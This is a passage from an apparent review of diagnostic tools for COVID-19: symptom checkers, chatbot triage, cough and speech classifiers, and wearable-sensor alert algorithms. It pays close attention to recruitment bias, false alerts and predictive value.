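The case for using CT as an early test has also weakened. Al-Momani (2024) states in *A Literature Review on the Relative Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest CT Scans* that no professional medical body recommends it for early detection. Sun and colleagues defend weaker tools by comparing their system with the white blood cell count in suspected appendicitis, which has an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 but still helps doctors decide what to do next. The comparison is reasonable when no better test is available. Where swab results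 come back within hours, an X-ray score with an AUC of 0.70 adds little to the diagnosis of infection, though the X-ray itself may still be essential for judging how ill the patient is.

Sun and colleagues still see a role for these systems where laboratory tests are scarce and at the start of a future pandemic. Their use in places with few tests is doubtful for mild disease, given the AUC of 0.60 that Murphy and colleagues measured in Lesotho and South Africa. At the start of a new pandemic, developers would have few confirmed cases for training a classifier or setting its threshold. A general pneumonia detector could be used from the first day, provided that staff treated its flags as a reason to examine the patient sooner and not as a diagnosis of the new disease.

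## Symptom checkers and cough recordings

People can use symptom checkers and cough classifiers at home with only a phone or a computer, usually without human review. In Singapore, a radiologist read every X-ray the software had scored, but someone who fills in an online questionnaire sees the result alone and may act on it straight away.

### How a checker turns answers into a risk

Users of a symptom checker enter their symptoms, and often their age, other illnesses and contact with infected people. The simplest checkers apply a fixed rule, such as classifying anyone with a fever or a cough as high risk. Others weigh the answers, for example by multiplying the odds of infection in the local population by a likelihood ratio for each symptom. The ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), as for a flag from an X-ray system.

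The Cochrane review *Signs and symptoms to determine if a patient presenting in primary care* (2022) estimated these ratios from prospective studies, mostly in emergency departments and outpatient test centres. The last column below applies each ratio to a group in which 27.4% of people are infected, the median prevalence in those studies.

| Symptom | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Chance of infection if present |
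|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 62% | 45% | 1.14 | 30% |
| Fever | 38% | 75% | 1.52 | 36% |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 76% | 0.96 | 27% |
| Loss of smell or taste | 39% | 92% | 4.99 | 65% |

A cough barely changes the estimate, because more than half of the uninfected people in these studies had one too. Fever is little more informative, since influenza, colds and bacterial pneumonia can cause both symptoms. A sore throat slightly lowers the chance of COVID-19, with a ratio of 0.81, because it is more common in the other illnesses that bring people to a clinic. Loss of smell or taste is far more informative, but a checker that required it would miss about 61% of infected people.

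Combining weak symptoms helps less than multiplying their ratios suggests. Multiplying the ratios for cough, fever and fatigue (also 1.52) would raise the chance of infection from 27% to about 50%, but this assumes that the three symptoms occur independently among both infected and uninfected people. They don't, since a single bout of influenza can cause all three. *Network Analysis of Outpatients to Identify Predictive Symptoms and Combinations of Symptoms*, a study of 3,248 people with symptoms at test centres in Geneva in spring 2020, found a respiratory cluster of symptoms, one related to fever and one related to loss of smell. Loss of smell was the strongest predictor of a positive swab, and a runny nose predicted a negative one. *Diagnostic Performance of Individual Symptoms to Predict SARS-CoV-2 RT-PCR Positivity*, which followed 883 suspected cases in primary care, also concluded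 that single symptoms had limited value for distinguishing COVID-19 from other illnesses.

Some scores in the Cochrane review reached sensitivities of up to 90% by combining symptoms with contact or travel history, age and the local rate of new cases. Much of that extra information is about exposure, which a checker can use only if the user knows they were exposed.

Most people in the review's studies had gone to a clinic or test centre because of the symptoms being studied, so the uninfected participants coughed more than the general public does. A cough is therefore probably somewhat better at distinguishing infected people from the general public than the table suggests. The review's search ended in June 2021, before Omicron, so its figures may not hold for later variants.

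### Ten web checkers on the same patients

Munsch, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Web-Based COVID-19 Symptom Checkers*, compared ten free checkers they found through Google in April 2020. The authors worked for Symptoma, which made one of the ten.

Three physicians extracted 50 COVID-19 cases from the medical literature. For controls, the team took 410 cases of other diseases from the *British Medical Journal*, all from before the outbreak, and kept only patients with at least one symptom on the World Health Organization's COVID-19 list. This restriction was sensible because including patients with none of those symptoms would have made every checker look specific. The team then entered each patient's symptoms into each checker. When a case report lacked the answer to a question, they chose "I don't know", or "No" if that option was unavailable. They then sorted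 the checkers' written advice into high, medium and low risk.

They ranked the checkers by F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which has a maximum of 1. They calculated it on repeated random samples of 50 COVID-19 cases and 50 controls, where a checker that flagged everybody would score 0.67.

| Checker | F1, only "high risk" counts as a flag | F1, "medium risk" counts too |
|---|---|---|
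| Symptoma | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Infermedica | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| US CDC | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Babylon | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cleveland Clinic | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Providence | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Apple | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Docyet | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Ada | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Your.MD | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Several checkers were hardly better than one that flagged everybody. Some of them called a case positive from one or two common symptoms, so they flagged almost anyone with a respiratory illness. The team noted that such a checker would flag, for example, a heavy smoker with a cough or someone with a fever from heatstroke. Other checkers required something highly specific, such as close contact with a confirmed case. They raised few false alarms but missed many infected patients who had not reported that contact.

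One control patient had a lung disease with fever, cough and shortness of breath, the three most frequent COVID-19 symptoms. The patient also had green sputum, a poor appetite and a history of smoking, which pointed to another diagnosis, but most of the checkers did not account for these. A doctor taking a history would normally ask about sputum, appetite and smoking.

The F1 score exaggerates some of the differences because it ignores the patients whom a checker correctly clears. Munsch and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which includes those patients and is 0 for guessing. When only "high risk" counted as a flag, Ada and the CDC had similar coefficients (0.27 and 0.30), although their F1 scores were 0.24 and 0.71.

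The cases were also biased. Published case reports from early 2020 lean towards severe illness. None of the controls could mention contact with a COVID-19 patient, so a checker that relied on contact looked more specific than it would be in real use.

Ada Health, whose checker had tied for last place in the first column, objected. In *Screening Tools*, Millen, Gilsdorf and colleagues (2021) argued that the study compared products with different purposes. They said Symptoma could use clinical findings such as a doctor's reading of a CT scan, while the other nine served worried people at home. They added that none of those nine offers a diagnosis, so a fair test would check whether each gives suitable advice for the user's symptoms, exposure and location.

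In *Authors' Reply to: Screening Tools*, Munsch, Martin and colleagues (2021) answered that members of the public use the same Symptoma engine. They wrote that without the clinical findings, its F1 score falls only from 0.92 to 0.90 and it still ranks first. They rejected a comparison based on advice because advice is hard to measure and open to bias.

The recalculation answers the point about CT scans, if readers accept figures from the company's own staff. The point about advice is stronger than it appears in the reply. A "medium risk" result with advice to stay at home and get a swab may be right, and researchers measure such advice by self-triage accuracy, which is how often a tool directs people to the right level of care. The 2025 review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found average accuracies from 26% to 88% across studies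 of symptom apps, and from 47% to 62% for members of the public deciding without help.

Symptoma's first place therefore matters less than the very different answers the checkers gave for the same patients. The team also wrote its own checker, a few lines of code that compared a patient's symptoms with the WHO's published frequencies. It scored 0.79, higher than eight of the ten products.

### Chatbots asked about symptoms

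General chatbots such as ChatGPT can ask about green sputum or smoking even if no programmer anticipated the question. The same 2025 review found that their average self-triage accuracy was between 58% and 70%, a narrower range than for symptom apps.

Newer models have done better on written questions, but they still make dangerous mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 respiratory questions from a patient's point of view in July 2026. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An acceptable answer had to be accurate and safe, mention the essential warning signs and recommend care that was urgent enough.

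| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all 150 questions | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| Acceptable, 20 questions on respiratory infections | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Care not urgent enough, 50 emergencies | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Same clinical advice when asked again | 94% | 89% | 85% |

The team chose equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, so the overall percentages do not reflect the mix of questions people usually ask. The emergencies matter most. Even the best chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of the 50 emergencies, and a person at home with severe breathlessness has nobody to catch the error.

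Accuracy can differ more between two chatbots than between either chatbot and a nurse. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses with two older chatbots at sorting children by urgency. For children with a cough, ChatGPT 4o was 76% accurate, Grok 3 was 36% accurate and the nurses were 48% accurate.

Xiao and colleagues graded only the chatbot's first answer, even when it had asked for more information. Real conversations can go better or worse than the first answer suggests. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a chatbot included the right condition among its top three suggestions in about 95% of written cases. When members of the public relayed the same cases in their own words, the figure fell to 34.5%, largely because they omitted or misdescribed details.

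Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether better questioning could prevent this. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. Four versions had to interview the user before listing possible diagnoses, and they were on average about 28% more accurate than the fifth, which let the user lead. In the 1,228 cases where users also reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the chatbot's top five suggestions included that diagnosis 77.7% of the time.

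Physicians who read the same conversations had much lower odds than the chatbot of listing the correct diagnosis. However, they could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, and the diagnosis counted as correct was the one the user remembered and typed in.

A top-five score is also a lenient test of COVID-19 diagnosis. A list containing a cold, influenza, COVID-19, bronchitis and sinusitis would count as correct for most people with a respiratory infection, but would not show which one they had. None of these studies reports a chatbot's sensitivity or specificity for COVID-19. Better questions can collect symptoms more completely, but even a complete list cannot distinguish between two infections that cause the same symptoms.

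### How a classifier listens to a cough

Developers hoped that software could use recordings to detect infections that a questionnaire would miss, even in people who felt well. An infection might change the airways or the voice in ways too subtle for a patient to notice.

Most audio classifiers first turn the sound into a picture called a spectrogram. *SympCoughNet* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. Software removes the silence and repeats each cough until it fills 3.84 seconds. It then divides the sound into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, each starting 10 milliseconds after the last. For each slice, a Fourier transform calculates how much energy the sound has at each frequency, and a set of filters groups the frequencies into 64 bands, spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches. The result is a grid of 384 time steps by 64 bands. A neural network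 can learn from this grid much as it learns from an X-ray, with a swab result as the label.

Speech gives the network more information than a cough does. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting COVID-19*, Husain, Simpkin and colleagues (2022) show a recording of a person who had recently tested positive and spoke about half as fast as a healthy speaker, with longer pauses and less crisp articulation. A comparison of two people is only an illustration, and anyone who is tired and breathless might speak this way.

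Early studies reported excellent results from weak data. Husain and colleagues reviewed 24 studies from April 2020 to August 2021 and reported that more than half had an AUC above 0.90. One claimed to detect every infected person without symptoms, but a classifier that labels everyone as infected would do the same. Most studies used public collections of recordings that volunteers had made at home, and four used voices from news interviews or social media. The smallest dataset had five recordings.

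By July 2022, Coppock and colleagues counted 93 published papers that reported evidence for detecting COVID-19 from sound. In 75 of them the AUC or F1 score was above 0.75, and in 44 it was above 0.90.

### The British test of 67,842 people

Coppock and colleagues checked these claims as part of the UK government's response to the pandemic. Between March 2021 and March 2022, they invited adults in England who had just had a swab to record themselves on a website and report their symptoms. Each volunteer read out the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", which contains a range of vowel and nasal sounds, then breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, and coughed three times in a row.

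After removing incomplete, late or unreliable records, the team had 67,842 people with a PCR result, of whom 23,514 were positive. It was the largest dataset of its kind with laboratory-confirmed results. The team set its analysis plan in advance, including which people would go into each training and test set, so nobody could choose a favorable comparison afterwards.

The researchers trained a type of network common in image recognition, a transformer called SSAST, and a simple classifier that used 6,373 hand-designed measurements of the sound. SSAST had first learned from more than two million general audio clips by filling in hidden patches of their spectrograms. It gave the best result on the random split, using the spoken sentence.

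| Test set for SSAST, spoken sentence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random split of all volunteers | 0.846 |
| Regions, ethnic groups and first languages held out of training | 0.800 |
| Volunteers who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.818 |
| Matched on age, gender and symptoms | 0.619 |
| Matched, and joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.621 |

The random split produced results like those in earlier papers. The next two rows show stricter tests of the kind reviewers usually request, and the model's performance dropped only slightly on both. The problem appeared only when the team compared infected and uninfected people with the same symptoms.

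Coughs did worse than speech. On the matched test set, the AUC was 0.561 for a single cough and 0.577 for three coughs.

### Recruitment bias

The volunteers came from two programmes. Test and Trace, the national testing service, swabbed people mostly because they had reported symptoms. REACT, a survey of how common the virus was, swabbed a random sample from the patient register, whether or not they felt ill, and supplied relatively more of the uninfected volunteers. So most of the infected volunteers had symptoms, while most of the uninfected had none.

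Coppock and colleagues show the effect by asking how well a single yes-or-no question, "Do you have any symptoms?", would detect COVID-19 in three groups. The general population in the table is the illustrative one with 2% prevalence from the earlier expected-utility example.

| | Volunteers in the study | General population | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 33.4% | 1.3% | 46.5% |
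| Infected, no symptoms | 1.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 17.5% | 19.6% | 46.5% |
| Uninfected, no symptoms | 47.8% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| Sensitivity of the question | 96% | 65% | 93% |
| Specificity of the question | 73% | 80% | 7% |
| AUC of the question | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The same question has a sensitivity of 96% among the volunteers but only 65% in the general population. The study included hardly any infected people who felt well, because they rarely had a reason to ask Test and Trace for a swab.

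For a yes-or-no question, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives 0.85 among the volunteers, about the same as the transformer's 0.846. A classifier could have reached that score just by detecting from people's voices whether they felt ill, and results on the random split would not have distinguished this from detecting COVID-19.

This is recruitment bias. Entry into the study depended on both symptoms and infection, which changes how strongly the two are correlated. The correlation was 0.66 among the volunteers and 0.15 in the illustrative population. The bias differs from an X-ray shortcut such as a side letter because COVID-19 does cause coughs, but the study design made that link look far stronger than it is.

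It also explains why testing on held-out regions and later dates revealed so little. People in a new region or a later month had entered the study through the same two programmes, so those test sets had the same exaggerated link. External validation on another group of volunteers can fail for the same reason. In a separate audio dataset that Coppock and colleagues examined, 84% of infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of uninfected people.

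Selection can also make a symptom look less useful than it is. In the clinics that the Cochrane review covered, most uninfected patients had come because they were ill, so a cough looked almost useless as a sign of COVID-19. Neither kind of study shows how well a symptom, or a classifier based on its sound, would perform in the general population.

### Matching, and what was left afterwards

Matching removes the link by choosing whom to compare. The team divided the volunteers in the test set into small groups with the same recruitment programme, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six health questions about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom at all. They kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in each group. If a group had 40 infected and 12 uninfected members, they would keep all 12 uninfected and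 a random 12 of the infected.

If infected and uninfected people in a group have blocked noses equally often, knowing that someone has a blocked nose doesn't help identify whether they are infected. Creating such a group excludes most of the data. One test set shrank from 11,121 people to 907 infected and 907 uninfected.

The remaining AUC of 0.619 is low but above 0.5, and it could in principle come from a sound that only COVID-19 causes. Matching the training data as well made little difference. The AUC rose to 0.635 on the matched test set and fell to 0.604 on the later one.

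To look for other explanations, the team replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. If the classifier had depended only on a sound unique to infection, this should have reduced it to guessing. The simple classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, so something other than infection probably contributed to the score. The team also removed the cases that a model could classify correctly using the ordinary variation among uninfected voices. The transformer's average of sensitivity and specificity then dropped to 0.51. Coppock and colleagues suspect that unreported symptoms or differences in recording conditions contributed, but describe the results as inconclusive.

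Another possible explanation is the fever, fatigue, headache and loss of smell that volunteers also reported, because the team did not match on these symptoms individually. Infected people in the matched set may still have been more feverish or tired than the uninfected people in it, and tiredness can change how someone reads a sentence aloud.

### What audio adds to a questionnaire

An audio classifier could still be worth using if it improved on the questions a symptom checker already asks. To test this, the team drew a new test set from their volunteers to match the symptoms, ages and genders of a general population. They compared the audio model, a model that used answers about symptoms and personal details, and a model that used both. They repeated the comparison for populations in which 10%, 20% and 30% of uninfected people have symptoms, since colds are more common at some times than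 others.

| AUC | 10% of uninfected have symptoms | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | 0.746 | 0.733 | 0.716 |
| Symptoms alone | 0.797 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
| Symptoms and audio | 0.819 | 0.787 | 0.761 |

Symptoms alone performed better than audio alone in every column. Adding audio to symptoms raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.787 in the middle column, a gain too consistent to be chance in a sample of this size.

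The gain shows that the recordings contained some information that the symptoms model lacked, but not that this information came from the virus. The symptoms model used cough, sore throat, shortness of breath and a runny nose, along with lung conditions, smoking, age, gender and ethnicity. It did not use fever, fatigue or loss of smell, although loss of smell is the most informative symptom in the Cochrane review. A question about loss of smell might have supplied some of the information that the recordings added.

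Results from the separate dataset are consistent with this interpretation. There, the symptoms model did include fever and loss of smell, and it reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the transformer and 0.66 for the classifier built by the dataset's developers. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the wider gap is only weak evidence for it.

The higher AUC also didn't reliably lead to better decisions. When the team applied their expected-utility formula, the combined model was better for some values of prevalence and isolation cost, and the symptoms model was better for others. They acknowledge that audio might still be useful for monitoring people passively, or where people have a reason to lie about their symptoms.

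### SympCoughNet and later audio models

Coppock and colleagues advise developers to record how people entered a study, to control for recruitment bias, and to report how much a recording adds to simpler methods. Lin and colleagues used the same British dataset a year later and followed only part of this advice.

The network SympCoughNet takes a cough recording and the answers to 14 symptom options. The answers strengthen or weaken different features of the sound as the network processes it. Its developers used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and did not match infected and uninfected people.

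| Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cough alone | 75.2% | 0.81 |
| Symptoms alone | 81.8% | Not reported |
| Cough and symptoms | 89.3% | 0.95 |
| Cough and random symptoms | 69.9% | 0.74 |

The AUC of 0.95 is less remarkable than it would be in the general population, because asking a single question about symptoms already gives an AUC of 0.85 in this sample. Symptoms alone were also more accurate than recordings alone, which agrees with the earlier finding.

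The cough recordings may not account for all of the rise from 81.8% to 89.3%. The symptoms-only model was a small three-layer network, so some of the difference may come from using a larger network. The recordings might also help to distinguish Test and Trace volunteers from REACT volunteers, which is useful for predicting infection only in this dataset.

Lin and colleagues also trained a network to predict each symptom from the cough. Its accuracy averaged 85% and was highest for diarrhoea, at 96%. Few volunteers had diarrhoea, so a network that always predicted "no" would be about as accurate. Accuracy was 63% for having a cough, the symptom that a cough recording might most plausibly reveal.

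The team knew of the matching result and argued that controlling for symptoms during training might lead a network to rely on other confounders. They instead controlled for confounders during testing by reporting results separately for men and women, for three age groups and for people with each symptom, which holds only one factor constant at a time. Among people with a cough the AUC was 0.85, but the infected people in that group could still have lost their sense of smell more often, and the network received reported smell loss as an input.

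The model performed much worse among people who shared a symptom that was itself a strong sign of COVID-19. The AUC was 0.72 among people with a fever and 0.64 among people who had lost their sense of taste. Accuracy in the second group was still 95%, presumably because nearly everyone in it was infected. Lin and colleagues report no separate result for people without symptoms, for whom a recording would be most valuable because they have no symptoms to report on a questionnaire.

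## Alerts from watches and other wearable sensors

A watch, ring or bracelet can collect data every night, even from people who have no symptoms to enter in a questionnaire. Researchers hoped that this data would reveal infections a few days early, before people knew to stay at home. But the software assesses each person every day, so even a small daily error rate produces many false alerts over weeks of use.

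### What the sensors measure

Most of these devices estimate the pulse from light reflected by blood under the skin. They use the pulse to calculate resting heart rate and heart rate variability, the slight variation in time between beats. Many also estimate breathing rate, skin temperature, movement and sleep. A fever usually raises heart rate and temperature, and a chest infection can speed up breathing.

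In an experiment described in McGill University's *Montreal researchers use AI and wearable sensors to detect inflammation*, researchers gave 55 healthy adults a live influenza vaccine to imitate an infection. The volunteers wore a ring, a watch and a sensor shirt, and a model trained on the recordings predicted close to 90% of surges in inflammation. The vaccine could imitate an infection because the body responds similarly to both, which also makes them hard to distinguish from watch data.

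Healthy people's resting heart rates vary too much for one alert threshold to suit everyone. With a threshold of 70 beats per minute, someone who normally rests at 75 would get an alert every day, while someone whose rate rose from 50 to 62 during an infection would get none. Developers therefore compare each wearer's readings with that person's own healthy baseline. The review *Artificial intelligence in infection surveillance* reports that resting heart rate predicted influenza-like illness significantly better when it was adjusted for differences between people than when a fixed threshold was used.

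### How NightSignal works

In *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (2021), Alavi, Bogu and colleagues tested NightSignal, a deliberately simple algorithm that needs only heart rate and step counts from a Fitbit or an Apple Watch.

The software averages the heart rate readings recorded between midnight and 7 a.m. while the wearer took no steps. It then compares this average with the wearer's baseline, the median of all the nightly averages so far. A median is the middle value, so a few unusual nights barely change it. For more than 80% of participants, the baseline after seven nights was already close to its three-month value.

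NightSignal classifies a night as normal if the wearer's heart rate is less than 3 beats per minute above the baseline, as a slight deviation if it is exactly 3 above, and as a clear deviation if it is 4 or more above. Each result can move the wearer between six states, of which three are green, two yellow and one red. Everyone starts in a green state, and abnormal nights on consecutive dates lead to the red state.

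For example, suppose a wearer's baseline is 58. One night at 63 raises no alert. If the next night's average is 62, the wearer has had two clear deviations in a row and gets a red alert. This rule filters out many single bad nights, but it delays the alert by a day when the wearer is infected.

The team chose a margin of 3 beats because participants' baselines typically fluctuated by that much over three months. They used nighttime readings because exercise and stress raise heart rate during the day. They also tested two algorithms that are more complicated and use hourly Fitbit data. RHRAD identifies hours that are unusual compared with the wearer's first month, and CuSum adds up how far the heart rate stays above its usual range.

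| | NightSignal | CuSum | RHRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people alerted in time | 67 of 84 (80%) | 29 of 40 (72%) | 29 of 42 (69%) |
| Specificity per daily result | 87.7% | 83.7% | 87.7% |

"In time" means by the day symptoms began or, for people without symptoms, by the day of diagnosis. NightSignal alerted 53 of the 66 people with symptoms and 14 of the 18 without. The early alerts came a median of three days before symptoms. NightSignal's lead over the other two is less certain than it looks in the table, because its 80% sensitivity includes Apple Watch users. Among Fitbit users it was 77%, and with so few cases the remaining gap could be due to chance.

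The study enrolled people from November 2020 to July 2021 and sent them alerts in real time. But 50 of the 84 infected participants had tested positive before they joined, so the software analysed their old recordings instead. Alavi and colleagues found similar results in the 34 people who tested positive after joining.

### How much of the 80% is chance

Specificity in the table is the share of daily results that were correctly green. At 87.7%, about one result in eight was a false red. Sensitivity is instead the share of infected people who had at least one red alert in a 21-day period. Over that many days, some of them would have had an alert even if the virus had no effect on their heart rate.

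Uninfected participants averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 red alerts per 21 days. Their alerts often came in runs, and the runs that participants annotated lasted about three and a half days on average. If all the alerts came in runs of that length, roughly a quarter to a third of uninfected people would have had a run in any given 21 days. Some of the 67 successes were therefore probably coincidences. In one case without symptoms, the alerts began 19 days before the diagnosis, quite possibly before the person had caught the virus.

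The algorithm did detect some effect of infection. People with COVID-19 averaged 3.4 red alerts in the same length of time, about three times as many as the others, and their alerts were concentrated between four days before symptoms and eleven days after.

### Vaccines, alcohol, stress and travel

Participants recorded what they had been doing when they received alerts. Those who had tested negative for COVID-19 most often reported stress, intense exercise and drinking alcohol. Travel, poor sleep and a stay at high altitude also set off alerts. Red alerts were 1.4 times as common over the winter holidays as during the rest of the year, probably because people were drinking, travelling or under stress.

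As expected from the Montreal experiment, many participants received alerts in the days after a COVID-19 vaccination, most often on the first or second night. Wearers can easily attribute such an alert to the vaccine, so someone who caught the virus at the vaccination centre could dismiss an alert caused by the infection.

Other infections cause alerts too. One participant had red alerts while ill but tested negative for COVID-19 on the fourth day of symptoms. The watch had correctly detected an illness, but it took a laboratory test on the eighth day to identify the cause as *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The alerts and symptoms faded after antibiotic treatment.

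### Google and Northwell's test on health care workers

The NightSignal study did not advise users to take a test, because its ethics approval did not allow it. Esmaeilpour, Natarajan and colleagues did ask people to test after every alert in *Detection of Common Respiratory Infections, Including COVID-19, Using Consumer Wearable Devices* (2024). The team, from Google and the New York hospital group Northwell Health, gave Fitbit watches to Northwell staff and affiliates between January and July 2022.

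Their algorithm used the resting heart rate, breathing rate and two measures of heart rate variability during sleep. It calculated how far each value was from the wearer's norm and arranged the last five days of results in a grid. A neural network processed this grid like an image, together with the wearer's age, gender and body mass index. The system needed 18 days to establish a baseline before it could make predictions.

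Of the 577 people who enrolled, 18 withdrew and 89 did not wear the watch often enough at night to receive any prediction. The other 470 completed the 16-week study. They received 665 alerts and took a test after 512 of them. The test was usually a PCR panel that also covered influenza, common cold viruses and other infections. The tests confirmed a respiratory infection in 63 cases and were negative in 449.

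| | Known infections | Preceded by an alert | PPV of the 665 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, laboratory PCR only | 31 | 28 (90%) | 4% |
| COVID-19, laboratory or home test | 45 | 29 (64%) | 4% |
| Any respiratory infection | 80 | 63 (79%) | 9% |

Esmaeilpour and colleagues report a positive predictive value (PPV) of 4% to 10%. They counted the 153 alerts that were not followed by a test as false, which may slightly understate the PPV. Among the alerts that led to a test, 12% correctly indicated a respiratory infection of some kind.

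The 90% detection rate is inflated. An alert led to a laboratory test, so the study was much more likely to find infections that the watch had already flagged. The study counted infected people who had no alert only if they took a test for another reason and reported it. Because it missed the rest, even the 64% for all known COVID-19 cases may be too high.

### Why 2% a day is more than one false alert each

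The study reported a false-positive rate of about 2% per daily prediction, well below NightSignal's 12%. A single swab test with that rate would wrongly flag about 2 in 100 uninfected people, but the watch makes a new prediction every day, so its false alerts accumulate.

The 470 wearers received 27,636 predictions, or about 59 each. At a false alert rate of 2.2%, that is about 1.3 false alerts per wearer. Someone who received a prediction every day for a year could expect about eight.

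False alerts were concentrated in certain people, so 172 of the 470 wearers (37%) never had one. If the alerts had fallen on people at random, the chance of having none in 59 predictions would have been 0.978⁵⁹, or 27%. One person had eight false alerts in 102 predictions, for reasons the team could not identify.

The PPV was low because infections were rare. The 27,636 predictions included 80 known infections, or one for every 345 predictions. Over 345 predictions, a 2.2% error rate produces about 7.5 false alerts. The algorithm caught 79% of the known infections, so there were on average 0.79 true alerts for every 7.5 false ones, a PPV of just under 10%. For COVID-19 alone, there was one known infection per 614 predictions, and the PPV fell to 4%.

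The same algorithm's alerts would be right much more often in a severe wave. If respiratory infections had been ten times as common and nothing else had changed, about half of the alerts would have been right. Esmaeilpour and colleagues give the incidence during the study as 198 cases per 100,000 people per week. Their own 45 COVID-19 cases suggest a rate closer to 500 or 600, but even at that rate, fewer than 1 wearer in 100 caught the virus in a given week.

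Alerts were still somewhat informative. On an ordinary day, at most about 2% of wearers were within eight days of a positive test for any respiratory infection, compared with 9% after an alert. Part of that difference arose because alerts prompted wearers to get tested.

Wearers returned 569 questionnaires on the day after an alert. They reported stress for 16% of these alerts, poor sleep for 14%, unusually hard exercise for 10%, and alcohol for 4%, while 36% had no explanation. These figures do not prove that stress caused the alerts, because health care workers are often stressed and the team did not compare the answers with answers from days without an alert.

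Symptoms separated true alerts from false ones better. About 81% of people with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 reported a cough, sore throat or runny nose, while 9% of those who tested negative after an alert reported symptoms. The comparison covers the ten days before and after the test, so some symptoms started too late to help. Even so, combining the watch with a daily symptom diary may help identify false alerts.

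### The COVID-RED trial

The Dutch COVID-RED trial tested that combination, as described in *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm* (Zwiers, Brakenhoff and colleagues, 2025). Researchers randomly assigned 17,825 adults to two groups. Everyone wore an Ava bracelet at night and recorded symptoms in an app each day. The bracelet, originally a fertility aid, measured heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate, skin temperature and blood flow in the skin every ten seconds.

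After a learning phase of up to three months, the app ran a different algorithm for each of two groups for three months, then swapped them. The control algorithm imitated Dutch testing policy and told people to take a test if they reported certain symptoms, such as a cough or a sudden loss of smell. The experimental algorithm used both the diary and the bracelet data. Participants wore the bracelet throughout, so they did not know which algorithm was running.

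The trial also collected blood samples for antibody tests, which can reveal infections that nobody had swabbed for. This avoided much of the problem in the New York study, where people without an alert were less likely to be diagnosed.

The team had planned to analyse participants who completed at least 80% of both the daily diary and the bracelet recordings, but only 16% did. They lowered the requirement to 60%, which left 3,811 people. *Increasing Retention in a Large-Scale Decentralized Clinical Trial* describes how the organisers tried to stop participants from dropping out.

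The main results come from the last three months of the trial, when an improved version of the experimental algorithm was running. They therefore compare two separate groups, despite the trial's crossover design.

| | Bracelet and symptoms | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,920 | 1,891 |
| Infected | 129 (6.7%) | 110 (5.8%) |
| Had at least one alert | 1,905 (99%) | 674 (36%) |
| Sensitivity | 99.2% | 46.4% |
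| Specificity | 0.8% | 65.0% |
| PPV | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The experimental algorithm detected 128 of 129 infections because it alerted almost every participant. Its PPV equaled the share of participants who were infected, so an alert gave a participant no information about whether they were infected. Symptoms alone were a weak guide, but people with an alert were at least somewhat more likely than average to be infected.

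Counting anyone with a single alert in three months as positive is a harsh test. Even the New York algorithm, with a daily false-alert rate of 2.2%, would have wrongly alerted more than four in five uninfected people over 90 days if its false alerts fell at random. Zwiers and colleagues therefore also checked whether each day's result was right, counting someone as positive from three days before symptoms until the day symptoms began. When they included infections found by antibody tests, the experimental algorithm had a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 50%, no better than chance. The symptom algorithm had a sensitivity of 28% and a specificity of 97%. These figures are rough, since they come from only 17 and 19 people.

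In the trial's most favourable result, the experimental algorithm gave its first alert a median of seven days before a positive test, compared with zero days for symptoms alone. However, the analysis covered only the seven days before the test, so an algorithm that sent an alert every day would have achieved the same median. Zwiers and colleagues acknowledge that frequent false alerts contributed to the early timing.

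The COVID-RED results do not support adding sensor data to daily symptom reports, at least with this algorithm, but they do not show that the bracelet data were useless. The developers had favoured sensitivity to find infections without symptoms, and a higher threshold might have worked better. The team could not calculate an AUC because the scores were proprietary, so it is unclear whether the scores ranked infected people above the others.

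The trial's economic evaluation concluded that using the system in the general population would probably not be cost-effective. In an interview with ContagionLive (2025), Zwiers suggested tuning future algorithms for hospital and care-home staff, who could then learn of an infection before passing it to patients. Each true alert would be more beneficial in those settings, but the New York study recruited hospital staff and its PPV was still at most 10%.

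### A reason to take a test

An alert can reasonably prompt someone to take a swab test and be careful until the result arrives. Quer, Kolbeinsson and colleagues simulated this policy in *Optimizing COVID-19 testing resources use with wearable sensors* (2024). If people had two tests a month and used them on random days, an infected person would be infectious and undetected for an average of 4.1 days. If they tested when a wearable alerted them, the average fell to 3.0 days, or to 2.2 if the software also used their reported symptoms. To reach an average of 2 days, people would need 12 tests a month on random days, 5 with a wearable alone, or 2.5 with a wearable and reported symptoms.

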